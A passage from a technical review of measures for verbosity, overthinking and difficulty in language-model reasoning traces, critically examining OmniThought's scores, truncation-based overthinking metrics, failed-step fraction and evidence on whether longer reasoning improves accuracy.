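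Judges who rate at random differ less when ratings cluster in the middle. Suppose 40% of ratings are 5, 20% each are 4 and 6, and 10% each are 3 and 7. Two judges who drew ratings at random from this distribution, without reading the traces, would differ by 1.2 on average, almost exactly the figure for human annotators. If each judge averaged three random draws per trace, as in the test, the difference would fall to about 0.7. A judge that always answered 5 would differ from a single random rating by 0.8 on average.

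A rough formula shows how much the missing information matters. If two judges' ratings follow bell curves with the same mean and the same standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

$$\text{mean absolute difference}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

A difference of 1.22 implies a correlation near zero if the standard deviation is 1.1, about 0.5 if it is 1.5, and about 0.7 if it is 2. The cognitive difficulty (CD) scores in OmniThought cluster around 4 and 5, with fewer traces towards either end.

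The figures could also make the judge look worse than it is. If the annotators rated every trace one point lower than QwQ-32B did, the mean difference would be 1 even though both ranked the traces in the same order. Order matters most when a developer picks among several traces for one problem, so a rank correlation within each problem would be more informative.

An error in the judge's rating carries over fully to CD but only by half to RV, because RV averages the rating with a length term. A disagreement of about 1 point would do little harm in an experiment that compares groups of traces more than 3 points apart, as Cai and colleagues do to test RV. It would do more harm when selecting only traces that score between 3 and 5.

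Cai and colleagues adopted the five bands because the judge's ratings were unstable when they defined each of the ten levels separately. When they defined only the bands and left the judge to choose between the two levels in each, repeated ratings of the same trace became more consistent. They also tried definitions in different languages, some written by people and some by a model, and trained models on the resulting scores. The wording made a negligible difference as long as the boundaries between bands were clear.

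This is useful practical advice, although it comes without supporting figures. A score also needs more than consistency, since a judge that gave every trace a 5 would be perfectly consistent.

### Scoring progress instead of elaboration

Li, Emad and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to measure wasted effort directly in *NaturalThoughts*. They collected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for questions from many fields and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rate each trace from 0 to 10. They prompted it to list the trace's steps and strategies, such as backtracking and self-verification, before giving a score. A 0 means the reasoning is efficient and doesn't ramble, and a 10 means the trace is long but its steps make no progress.

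A long solution in which every step is necessary should therefore get a low score from this judge and a high RV. The rambling score is closer to what most people mean by verbose, but it doesn't penalize omissions. A trace that skips essential steps can score 0 because it doesn't ramble.

The score separated traces poorly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples with low, medium or high scores, and compared the results with those from a random selection of the same size.

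| Training examples | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rambling | 37.0 | 59.1 | 54.8 | 26.7 | 44.4 |
| Medium rambling | 37.2 | 62.1 | 57.5 | 28.9 | 46.4 |
| High rambling | 38.4 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 28.7 | 45.9 |
| Random | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 28.8 | 46.4 |

MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are large collections of questions from many academic subjects. The medium group did best of the three, but no better than random selection. Li and colleagues suspect that the low group lacked useful reasoning and the high group had too many incoherent traces. They note that the scores mostly fell within a narrow range, which would make them a weak signal for choosing examples.

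People can label the wasted reasoning instead. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,236 traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each trace into an average of 16 sections, one per subtask. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then marked a section as useful if it helped lead to the right answer.

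On average, 73% of a trace's sections were useful. The figure was 70% for QwQ-32B-Preview and higher for DeepSeek-R1. But about 68% of the models' attempts to reflect on their work achieved nothing.

Labels of this kind locate the waste, including a detour in the middle of an otherwise efficient trace. A related measure, the Failed-Step Fraction, counts the steps in attempts that the model abandons. But a section can be useless because it is wrong or because it is redundant, and He and colleagues chose traces likely to contain errors. Their 27% of useless sections is therefore a poor estimate of the padding in typical correct traces. The models also date from late 2024 and early 2025.

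### Cutting the trace short

For several measures from 2026, researchers cut a finished trace at successive points, make the model answer from what remains, and check whether that answer is right, so nobody has to judge whether a passage is useful. Yu and colleagues' test of causal importance also cuts the trace and makes the model answer, but it does not check whether the answer is right.

The measures differ in the point after which they count steps as unnecessary. For example, suppose the correct answer is 12 and a trace has six equal steps, with the model's answers after each step being 9, 12, 12, 12, 9 and 9. A measure based on the first correct answer, which comes after step 2, counts the last four steps as unnecessary and the outcome as harmful. A measure based on when the model first reaches its final answer, right or wrong, counts the last five steps as unnecessary.

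Guan and colleagues look for the point of highest accuracy. They divide each trace into steps of about 256 tokens and sample 16 answers after every step, as well as 16 with no reasoning at all. If $P(k)$ is the share of correct answers after step k, $L(k)$ the number of tokens up to that point, n the last step and $k^*$ the earliest step at which P reaches its maximum, then

$$\text{OR}=1-\frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)},\qquad \text{AD}=P(k^*)-P(n)$$

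The Overthinking Ratio (OR) is the fraction of the trace that comes after accuracy first reaches its maximum. Accuracy Degradation (AD) is the accuracy lost between that point and the end of the trace. If an 8,000-token trace first reaches its maximum of 16 correct answers out of 16 at 3,000 tokens and ends with 14, OR is 62.5% and AD is 12.5 percentage points.

Across 92,448 traces from six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on average 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the best point, and accuracy was 9.0 points lower at the end than at that point.

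| Benchmark | Accuracy with no reasoning | Accuracy with full reasoning | OR | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1 | 67.2 | 57.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 69.1 | 94.6 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0 | 63.2 | 61.4 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 12.4 |

MATH-500 had the most surplus reasoning of any benchmark but the smallest loss of accuracy. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between OR and AD was −0.33. Wasted length and lost accuracy are therefore different problems that need separate scores. The ratio also varied by an average of 20 percentage points between traces from the same model on the same question.

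Both figures are probably too high because they depend on the maximum of many noisy measurements. If a model is right half the time wherever its trace stops, then with 16 answers at each of 33 points, the highest measured share of correct answers will be about 75% by chance. That gives an apparent loss of 25 points even though accuracy never changed. This may help explain why AD is high on GPQA-Diamond, where the models are often unsure, and low on MATH-500, where they are nearly always right.

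Guan and colleagues' own check also suggests that sampling fewer answers inflates OR and AD. With only 4 answers per point, the average OR rises to 74.7% and AD to 11.1 points. Both fall steadily as the number of answers increases to 16, and neither has levelled off by then. The team's 95% confidence interval for OR, 63.1% to 65.6%, treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for this bias.

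OR has two further weaknesses. First, if a model never gets a problem right, the maximum is zero and first occurs at the start, so OR counts the whole trace as overthinking, which is an odd way to describe a failed attempt at a hard problem. Second, the model may write up to 4,096 tokens of answer after each cut, which leaves room to continue reasoning outside the part that OR measures.

### Losing a correct answer

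In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish verbose overthinking from harmful overthinking. They split a reasoning trace at line breaks, get one answer after each segment, and find the first correct one. The rest of the trace is verbose overthinking if the final answer is also correct, and harmful overthinking if the final answer is wrong. Most of their experiments use models that reason about images, but they also tested two models on text.

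| Model and benchmark | Final accuracy | Accuracy when stopped at the first correct answer | Harmful overthinking | Segments written | Segments when stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| Intern-S1, GPQA | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| Intern-S1, AIME 2025 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 | 514.2 | 144.9 |

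The gain from perfect stopping and the rate of harmful overthinking are the same number, because both measure how many traces were right at some point but wrong at the end. The large gain therefore isn't independent evidence of the high rate.

Some of these lost answers may have been only guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and five independent guesses include the right one 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should then cause more harmful overthinking on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. On the image benchmarks, among questions the models solved at some point, the rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for open ones. This is evidence against pure guessing, but it isn't conclusive because the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty. They also repeated the test on one model and benchmark with different random seeds, stopping prompts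 and answer-extraction programs, and their estimates of when the model first reached the correct answer remained highly correlated.

When Caldarella and colleagues ended each trace once five consecutive segments gave the same answer, average length on the image benchmarks fell from 17.2 segments to 8.9, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping early therefore lost more correct answers than it protected from later mistakes.

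They also report that harmful overthinking increased from 10.1% to 18.4%, which is hard to reconcile with their definition. Final accuracy plus harmful overthinking should equal the share of traces that reached a correct answer at any point. Cutting traces short can't increase that share, yet the sum rose from 76.6% to 82.7%.

Finding the first correct answer or the most accurate point requires knowing the solution, so these measures can't be used to decide when a deployed model should stop. They could still inform training, where the problems come with known answers.

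### Reasoning after the answer

All of these measures can wrongly count checking as waste. The trace for $x e^x$ that ends by differentiating the result reaches the correct answer before this check, so a truncation test counts the check as surplus. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar boundary, the first sentence at which a program can verify a correct answer, but explicitly doesn't assume that everything after it is redundant.

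*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that, in five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer, whether right or wrong. The paper also compared ways to stop reasoning early without knowing the correct answer. On a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, stopping when consecutive trial answers agreed saved 82% of the tokens but reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 58.0% to 35.1%. The model could produce a stable answer while it was still exploring the problem or correcting itself.

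Their own method, PUMA, also looks for repetition in the reasoning. A small model compares each step with the one before it and flags steps that add nothing new. PUMA stops the reasoning only if the trial answers at flagged steps agree and the reasoning model assigns them high probability. On the same R1-Distill model, it saved 36% of the tokens, with an accuracy of 60.2%. Across all five models, it saved 26% on average without reducing accuracy. That is roughly half of the tokens the models wrote after first reaching their final answers.

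## Whether longer reasoning gives better answers

Tests that cut finished traces short compare points along a single trace. A broader claim is that, for each model and problem, accuracy rises with trace length up to some best length and then falls. A plausible theory supports this claim and plenty of data fit it, but most of the data compare long and short traces that a model happened to write, and models tend to write more when they are having trouble with a problem.

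### Why there might be a best length

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, express this trade-off as a formula for long sums. Suppose a problem has T additions and the model solves it in N equal steps. M stands for the model's ability, roughly the number of additions it can handle in one step, and C for the longest sum its training prepared it for. At each step the model may pick the wrong part of the sum to work on, with probability T/C, or get that part wrong, with probability T/(NM). The answer is right only if every step is right, so, leaving out a constant factor, accuracy is

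$$A(N)=\left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^{N}$$

The table gives this accuracy, in per cent, for a hypothetical case with T = 20, M = 40 and C = 1,000, and then with M or T doubled.

| Steps | Starting case | Model twice as able | Twice as many additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 73.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 73.5 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 54.5 | 72.5 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 71.3 | 26.9 |
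| 10 | 48.9 | 63.4 | 23.2 |
| 20 | 40.2 | 51.9 | 15.8 |

The best number of steps is 3 in the starting case, 1 or 2 for the abler model and 4 for the longer sum. In general it is

$$N^*=\frac{T}{M}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+1}$$

where Z is a number below −1 that depends only on T/C. Doubling the model's ability halves the best number of steps. Doubling the additions raises it by less than double, so harder problems call for bigger steps as well as more of them.

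The peak in this example is low and broad because halving the size of a step halves its chance of error but doubles the number of steps. Wu and colleagues extend the result to other error functions, including some where errors rise faster than step size, and splitting should help more in those cases. A bigger limitation is that no step can repair an earlier one. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as more ways to divide a problem, so in the formula a check that would catch a slipped sign only adds another chance of error.

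Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, get a similar curve from a different starting point. They treat answering as a choice among K possible answers, and reasoning as a way to replace one large choice with n smaller ones. Their bound on the error of a choice among m options grows as $m^{2/d}$, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. With n equal choices, the total is proportional to

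$$n\,K^{2/(dn)}$$

For 1,000 possible answers and d = 3, this comes to 100 for a direct answer, 20 for two steps, 12.6 for five and 15.8 for ten. The minimum is at $n^*=(2/d)\ln K$, which is 4.6 steps here. A more capable model captures more of the relevant dimensions, which raises d and shortens the best trace.

Nadgir and colleagues dispute that harder problems necessarily need longer reasoning, because their formula for the greatest possible gain over a direct answer doesn't contain the reasoning length, n. But n is absent only because they have already substituted its best value, which rises with the number of possible answers, K. The best n rises slowly, only doubling when K goes from a thousand to a million. Their better argument is that a problem can be hard for reasons unrelated to the number of steps it needs.

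### Tests of the theory

The cleanest tests use small networks trained from scratch, because the experimenter can set the length of the reasoning. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of different depths on sums. A token in the prompt set how many additions the model did in each step. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps grew. The best number of steps was higher for longer sums and lower for deeper networks. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps and 68% with 24, and reinforcement learning with an outcome reward moved the model towards using 5 steps. A 6-layer network trained only on solutions of the best length beat a 9-layer network trained on mixed lengths.

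These networks only do addition, and they can't revise their reasoning partway through. To test full-sized models, Wu and colleagues used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes to generate 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 questions from the hardest level of MATH. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter one. In a separate test of the smallest model on 100 questions, the correlation between a question's difficulty and its most accurate solution length was 0.57.

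Both results fit the theory, but the method is noisy. With sixty solutions spread over many lengths, there are few at each, so which length appears most accurate depends partly on luck. For the same reason, the reported accuracy gap of up to 40 percentage points between the 72-billion-parameter model's solutions of the best length and its longest ones is probably too large. Because the theory predicts that more capable models take bigger steps, a solution with fewer steps may not have proportionally fewer tokens.

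Nadgir and colleagues varied reasoning length by changing the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and MATH-500. When testing DeepSeek-V3 on AIME, they split the problems into four groups by difficulty. They chose the boundaries that gave the clearest signal, but the hardest group still showed no clear best length. They acknowledge that these experiments don't settle whether one exists.

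Gan, Hao and Liu (2025), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, looked instead at the length that models settle on during reinforcement learning. In their theory, short traces stop too far from the solution and long ones become too sensitive to the details of the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model settled on longer traces for harder problems, from GSM8K up through the five levels of MATH, and within each model family larger models settled on shorter traces. But the length a model settles on doesn't necessarily give the most accurate answers. Gan and colleagues found similar final lengths with five algorithms and argue that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect the final length. In the vision-language experiment described earlier, however, responses grew during training with GRPO and shrank when GSPO replaced it.

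Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, separated two kinds of difficulty using ten tasks that a simple machine could solve by moving between a fixed set of states. Deciding whether 00110 contains an even number of ones, for instance, takes five moves, one per digit, between two states, "even" and "odd". They varied the number of moves and the number of states, and found the reasoning length at which each model was most accurate. Averaged over 11 models, that length had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of moves but only 0.23 with the number of states. So the prediction that harder problems need longer reasoning holds best when "harder" means more steps in sequence.

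Predicting the best length for new problems and keeping only answers close to that length also raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 2.7 points and o3-mini's by 1.2. However, most of the models ran with sampling turned off, which normally gives one trace per problem. The long and short traces therefore came largely from different problems, and those with long traces may simply have been harder.

### How difficulty creates a false link

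Wrong answers tend to have longer traces than right ones. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten answers to each GSM8K and MATH question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models. On MATH, the R1-Distill model's right answers averaged 2,907 tokens and its wrong ones 6,521.

Wrong answers can be longer on average than right ones even if length has no effect on accuracy, because harder questions can lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on an easy question, with 90% accuracy, and 8,000 on a hard one, with 30% accuracy. Over many attempts, split equally between the two questions, its right answers average 2,750 tokens and its wrong ones 7,125.

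Comparing answers to the same question removes this problem. Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question by length. The R1-Distill model was most accurate with its second-shortest answers on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K, while DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview did best with its shortest answers on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. A limit of about 8,000 tokens may have exaggerated the drop in accuracy among the longest answers, since unfinished answers count as wrong.

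*Don't Overthink it* (2025) excludes unfinished traces and finds the same pattern. Choosing the shortest of several traces for a question, rather than a random one, raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model. Choosing the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the benchmarks.

Two attempts at the same question can differ in difficulty. Suppose that in 70% of attempts the model finds a good approach, writes 2,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time. In the other 30% it starts badly, tries several alternatives over 6,000 tokens and is right half the time. The short attempts are far more accurate, but stopping the long ones at 2,000 tokens would probably lower their accuracy. Choosing the shortest answer still helps because it selects attempts that went well, but this doesn't show what would happen if training made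 every attempt short.

### Same plan, different length

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to remove this remaining difference. They sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, then paired traces that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. A model judge decided whether the plans matched after reading the traces with the numbers masked. The traces were not rewritten, so both traces in each pair were the model's own reasoning.

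The table shows the accuracy of the longer traces minus that of the shorter ones on MATH-500, in percentage points. The result depends on which model judges whether two plans match, so Wang and Reid repeated the judging with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Models | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
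| Non-reasoning models | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For independently trained reasoning models, including Qwen3, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and gpt-oss, the difference in accuracy was −0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to about zero. For one Qwen3-4B model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 in unpaired samples, but almost no correlation in paired samples with the same plan.

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are an exception that is hard to explain. Other models with the same base, teacher and training recipe didn't gain from longer reasoning, so Wang and Reid attribute the effect to the particular released weights. The effect is small, and two of the five R1-Distill models don't show it clearly on their own. Some non-reasoning models also gained on GSM8K, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points.

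A model labelled the surplus text in each longer trace without knowing which answers were right. Elaboration and restatement were no more common in pairs where the longer trace won than in pairs where it lost. Checking was more common in the wins, both for R1-Distill and for the independent reasoning models. Testing a result by substituting it back into the problem was also more common in R1-Distill's wins. Results from a second labelling model and from two word-count analyses that used no model agreed with these findings. The evidence on checking is correlational, since nobody inserted or deleted the checks.

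Wang and Reid also ran experiments in which they controlled the text. In one, a model only had to finish a worked solution. Padding a terse solution with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points across six models. A solution of roughly the same length with real explanation gave higher accuracy than the padded one on all six, by 2 to 25 points. This suggests that the additional computation from extra tokens doesn't help much by itself. In another experiment, compressing a model's own 300-word reasoning to about 27 words while keeping its logical structure had no detectable effect on accuracy.

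Some of the evidence favors elaboration. Models were typically 1 to 4 points more accurate when given a wordy version of a calculation than a terse version of the same one, though not on every benchmark. But the numbers were masked in both versions. A terse calculation is nearly meaningless without its numbers, whereas a wordy one still shows, for example, that someone bought toys and gave some away. A model reading its own complete trace has the numbers, so it doesn't need that help.

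The paired comparison has limits too. Many reasoning models already solve over 90% of MATH-500, which leaves little room for longer traces to help. Because both traces in a pair follow the same plan, the comparison also leaves out attempts where the model drops its plan and tries another.

### Abandoned attempts

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied those attempts in ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss. They sampled 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then turned each trace into a graph of steps and marked the steps in branches that the model had given up on. The Failed-Step Fraction (FSF) is

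$$\text{FSF}=\frac{\text{steps in abandoned branches}}{\text{all steps}}$$

If a trace has 16 steps and the model abandons an approach that took 4 of them, FSF is 0.25. A step counts as failed only if the model abandons it, so a trace can reach a wrong answer and still have an FSF of zero.

Feng and colleagues compared FSF with two simpler measures, the length of the trace and the share of its text spent on review. Review meant rereading, checking, restating or undoing earlier work without moving forward. They subtracted each question's average from every measurement so that differences in difficulty between questions couldn't by themselves produce a correlation. Longer traces and more review usually went with lower accuracy, but not in every model, and on mathematics Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate when it reviewed more. A higher FSF went with lower accuracy in all ten models on both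 datasets.

Feng and colleagues' finding about review seems to contradict Wang and Reid's finding about checking, but review is a broader category than checking, and a model has more to review when an attempt is going badly. Among traces that follow the same plan, a check is more likely to simply help.

FSF also helps in choosing among answers. With 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, picking the one with the lowest FSF raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 points over picking at random, generally more than picking by length or review did. Feng and colleagues present this as causal evidence, but choosing among finished traces doesn't change any of them. The result shows that FSF predicts correctness, which it could do even if a high FSF were only a symptom of a bad attempt.

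Their other experiment does test causation. They took 80 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b that ended in wrong answers, and cut each one off just after an abandoned branch. The model then continued each trace eight times with the branch intact, eight times with it deleted, and eight times with it replaced by a short summary. The table shows the percentage of continuations that were correct.

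| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the failed branch raised scores by 8 to 14 points in all four cases. The text before the branch was identical, so the branch itself made the difference. When a model writes "that doesn't work" and starts again, the failed attempt stays in its context and apparently continues to influence it. In three of the four cases, replacing the branch with a summary worked almost as well as deleting it, which suggests that the harm comes mostly from the details of the attempt and less from the information that it failed.

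The traces all ended in wrong answers, though, so they are more likely to contain branches that did harm. An abandoned attempt can also rule out a tempting mistake or turn up a fact that the model uses later. Deleting branches from traces that ended correctly would show how often abandoned attempts help.

### Training one model to different lengths

Training with a length penalty changes everything the model writes, including its plans, checks and dead ends. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured the combined effect. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters many times. For each model and task, they kept the data and number of steps the same and varied only the method and strength of length control. Each run produced a version of the model with its own typical output length.

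On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of problems with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without a penalty solved 19.5% with over 12,000. An R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion parameters also did best at an intermediate length on four mathematics benchmarks and on code generation tests. Nohara and colleagues ruled out unequal computing time and the limit on answer length as explanations for the R1-Distill result, because they found the same pattern when they compared versions after equal computing time instead of equal steps, and when they doubled the limit to 64,000 tokens.

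The pattern had exceptions. The unpenalised version of Qwen3-1.7B matched or slightly beat the best penalised ones, and on AIME 2025 both Qwen3 models kept improving up to the longest outputs, with Qwen3-4B-Base rising from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that AIME 2025 is hard enough that the best length is longer than any they tested. That fits the theory, but the two exams come from the same competition and Qwen3-4B-Base's best scores on them are only three points apart. With 30 problems in each exam, the particular problems could account for much of the difference. The 24.7% figure is also slightly inflated because it is the best of several settings.

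To explain why accuracy falls when reasoning gets long, Nohara and colleagues looked at how answers vary across repeated samples. They used two measures: mode accuracy, which is accuracy under majority voting, and mode leakage, which is the average share of samples that differ from the most common answer.

| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 9 right, 1 wrong | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers |
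| Problem B | 2 right, 6 with the same wrong answer, 2 with others | 4 right, 6 different wrong answers |
| Sample accuracy | 55% | 50% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 50% |

A single answer from the long version is less likely to be right, but its most common answer is right on both problems. The experiments showed a milder form of this divergence. As outputs grew longer, the accuracy of the most common answer (mode accuracy) generally kept rising after the accuracy of single answers (sample accuracy) had levelled off or begun to fall. Mode leakage rose among the longest outputs.

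A likely reason is that longer reasoning lets the model find the right answer to more problems but also gives each sample more chances to go wrong. These mistakes are the accumulating errors in Wu and colleagues' theory, but majority voting can undo much of the damage because samples that go wrong in different ways reach different wrong answers, and no single one wins the vote. The best length therefore depends on how a developer uses the model. A system that samples many answers and takes a vote can benefit from traces that are too long for a system that answers once.

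### Verbosity as a cause

These results are compatible if different kinds of extra length have different effects. Among traces with the same plan, the extra length is mostly explanation, restatement and checking, and it makes almost no difference to whether independently trained reasoning models get mathematics problems right. Verbosity, meaning the use of more words than necessary, is therefore a poor explanation for their errors. Removing it should save tokens with little loss of accuracy, provided the checks stay.

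Across separate attempts at the same question, a long trace is largely a symptom of an attempt going badly. That is enough to justify preferring a shorter trace when several are available. Only the deletion experiment gives evidence about what causes the errors, and it suggests the cause is abandoned attempts rather than length in general.

Comparing differently trained versions of a model comes closest to the choice a developer actually faces. In such comparisons, reinforcement learning without a length penalty can produce a less accurate model than the same training with a moderate penalty. The extra tokens may not have caused the loss, because a penalty also changes which attempts the training reinforces. A moderate penalty might help mainly by discouraging dead ends, while a harsh one might reduce accuracy by removing necessary steps and checks. Measuring FSF and the amount of checking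 in each of Nohara and colleagues' trained models would test these explanations.

A useful check, a restated step and an abandoned approach can all raise a verbosity score such as OmniThought's RV. Whether training on lower-scoring traces helps will depend on which of these they leave out.

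## How difficulty for the learner is scored

A correct trace of sensible length can still be a poor example for a student that can't reproduce its methods. Cai and colleagues created the Cognitive Difficulty (CD) score for this reason.

There is good evidence that the best traces for one student aren't the best for another. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models write traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned five students on each teacher's traces and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-3B averaged 34.2% after training on traces from Qwen-3-8B, but only 29.6% with traces from the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Qwen-3-14B did better with DeepSeek-R1's traces, averaging 77.1%, compared with 74.6% for Qwen-3-8B's. These results don't establish that advanced methods were the obstacle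 for the smaller student, because traces can be hard to learn from for other reasons.

### Problem, method and text

A problem, the method used to solve it and the written solution can differ in difficulty. The triangle problem from earlier is easy, but the cross product is a harder way to solve it than subtracting right-angled triangles from a rectangle. How hard a cross-product solution is for a particular student also depends on how the teacher wrote it and what the student has already seen.

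In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a trace by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, contains the note "Check no extra trick: cross product magnitude?" The researchers measured how much probability the student, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave each token. After "cross", "product" ranked first, so the term was familiar to the student. But "no" ranked only 504th and "trick" 1,414th. The note's clipped, private shorthand was much less familiar to the student than its mathematics.

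### The Cognitive Difficulty rubric

CD is meant to measure the difficulty of the method. Its rubric has five bands, and Cai and colleagues give an example for each.

| CD | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Elementary facts or one trivial operation | Adding 2 and 3 |
| 2–3 | Multi-step arithmetic, listing cases, chaining basic rules | Adding the first five multiples of 7 |
| 4–5 | Early undergraduate logic or algebra, with one non-obvious insight | Simplifying $(x^2-4)/(x-2)$ and evaluating it at $x=5$ |
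| 6–7 | Advanced undergraduate techniques, such as determinants or dynamic programming | Using a standard theorem to find how fast $T(n)=2T(n/2)+n$ grows |
| 8–9 | Graduate-level abstraction, nested proofs, intricate analysis of algorithms | Proving that there are infinitely many primes |

The verbosity examples all use the same integral, but the difficulty examples use a different problem for each band, so they don't show how to rate two methods for the same problem. Choosing among traces requires that comparison.

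Some of the rubric's examples also fit their descriptions badly. Factorising $x^2-4$ is school algebra. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is an example of graduate-level abstraction, though it takes a few lines and appears in many introductory books. The proof probably also appears many times in a language model's training data, so a model may reproduce it more reliably than a long multiplication, which would score near the bottom of the rubric. The rubric orders methods roughly as schools and universities teach them. This rests on the assumption, which Cai and colleagues don't test, that what is hard for people is hard for models.

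The judge is again QwQ-32B. Its prompt defines difficulty as the competence "required for a model to follow and reproduce the chain faithfully". It then lists the approach, the techniques and the "overall difficulty" as factors to consider, and the last factor could easily bring the difficulty of the problem back into the score. The prompt doesn't specify a student model, so a trace has the same CD whether the student has 1 billion or 32 billion parameters. The developer has to decide afterwards which scores suit which student.

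Across OmniThought's correct traces, CD scores form a roughly bell-shaped distribution that peaks at 4 and 5. Cai and colleagues infer from the upper end that strong teachers write some traces that small models are unlikely to understand. That is plausible, but the scores are only the judge's ratings, and no student model was involved. The clustering also makes the score less useful for selecting traces. Most traces score within a point or two of each other, and a typical disagreement between the judge and a human annotator is about one point, which can change which trace looks easier.

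### Traces from models of different sizes

Cai and colleagues support the link between difficulty and model size with a test on three R1-Distill models. Each model solved the MATH-500 problems, and DeepSeek-R1 rated every trace three times for CD. The average rating was 4.5 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 6.2 for the 7-billion one and 7.3 for the 32-billion one. They conclude that difficult traces may be unsuitable for models with limited capacity.

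The test shows which methods models use when they write, but they may be able to learn others. A small model might rely on basic methods because it has seen too few examples of better ones, in which case it needs advanced traces. However, DeepSeek trained all its distilled models on the same samples, so the smallest had the same chance as the largest to learn advanced methods. If it still writes simpler traces, it may have been unable to learn from the harder ones. But the models also started from different base models, and Cai and colleagues don't describe any control for length or correctness. The smallest model presumably failed more often, and a judge may rate a failed attempt differently from a finished solution.

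DeepSeek-R1's average rating of 7.3 for the largest model's MATH-500 traces is strange, because it would mean that the model routinely solved school competition problems with methods beyond early undergraduate level. The ratings may partly reflect something else, such as how thorough the traces were. QwQ-32B's ratings of the OmniThought traces peak at 4 to 5, even though QwQ-32B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 generated them and the collection favours problems that take long traces to solve. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a student whose own traces average 6.2 with one judge is ready for traces that another judge rates 6.

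Training the same student on traces of different difficulty is a more direct test, and Cai and colleagues' selection experiments come closer to it. In their earlier paper, they instead had a model sort traces by whether a small model could follow them.

### Likelihood under the student

Researchers can also run the student model over a finished trace and record the probability it gives to each token. This takes one pass through the text and doesn't require generating new text or using a judge. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A token with a probability of 90% has a surprisal of 0.11, and one with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of 3.0.

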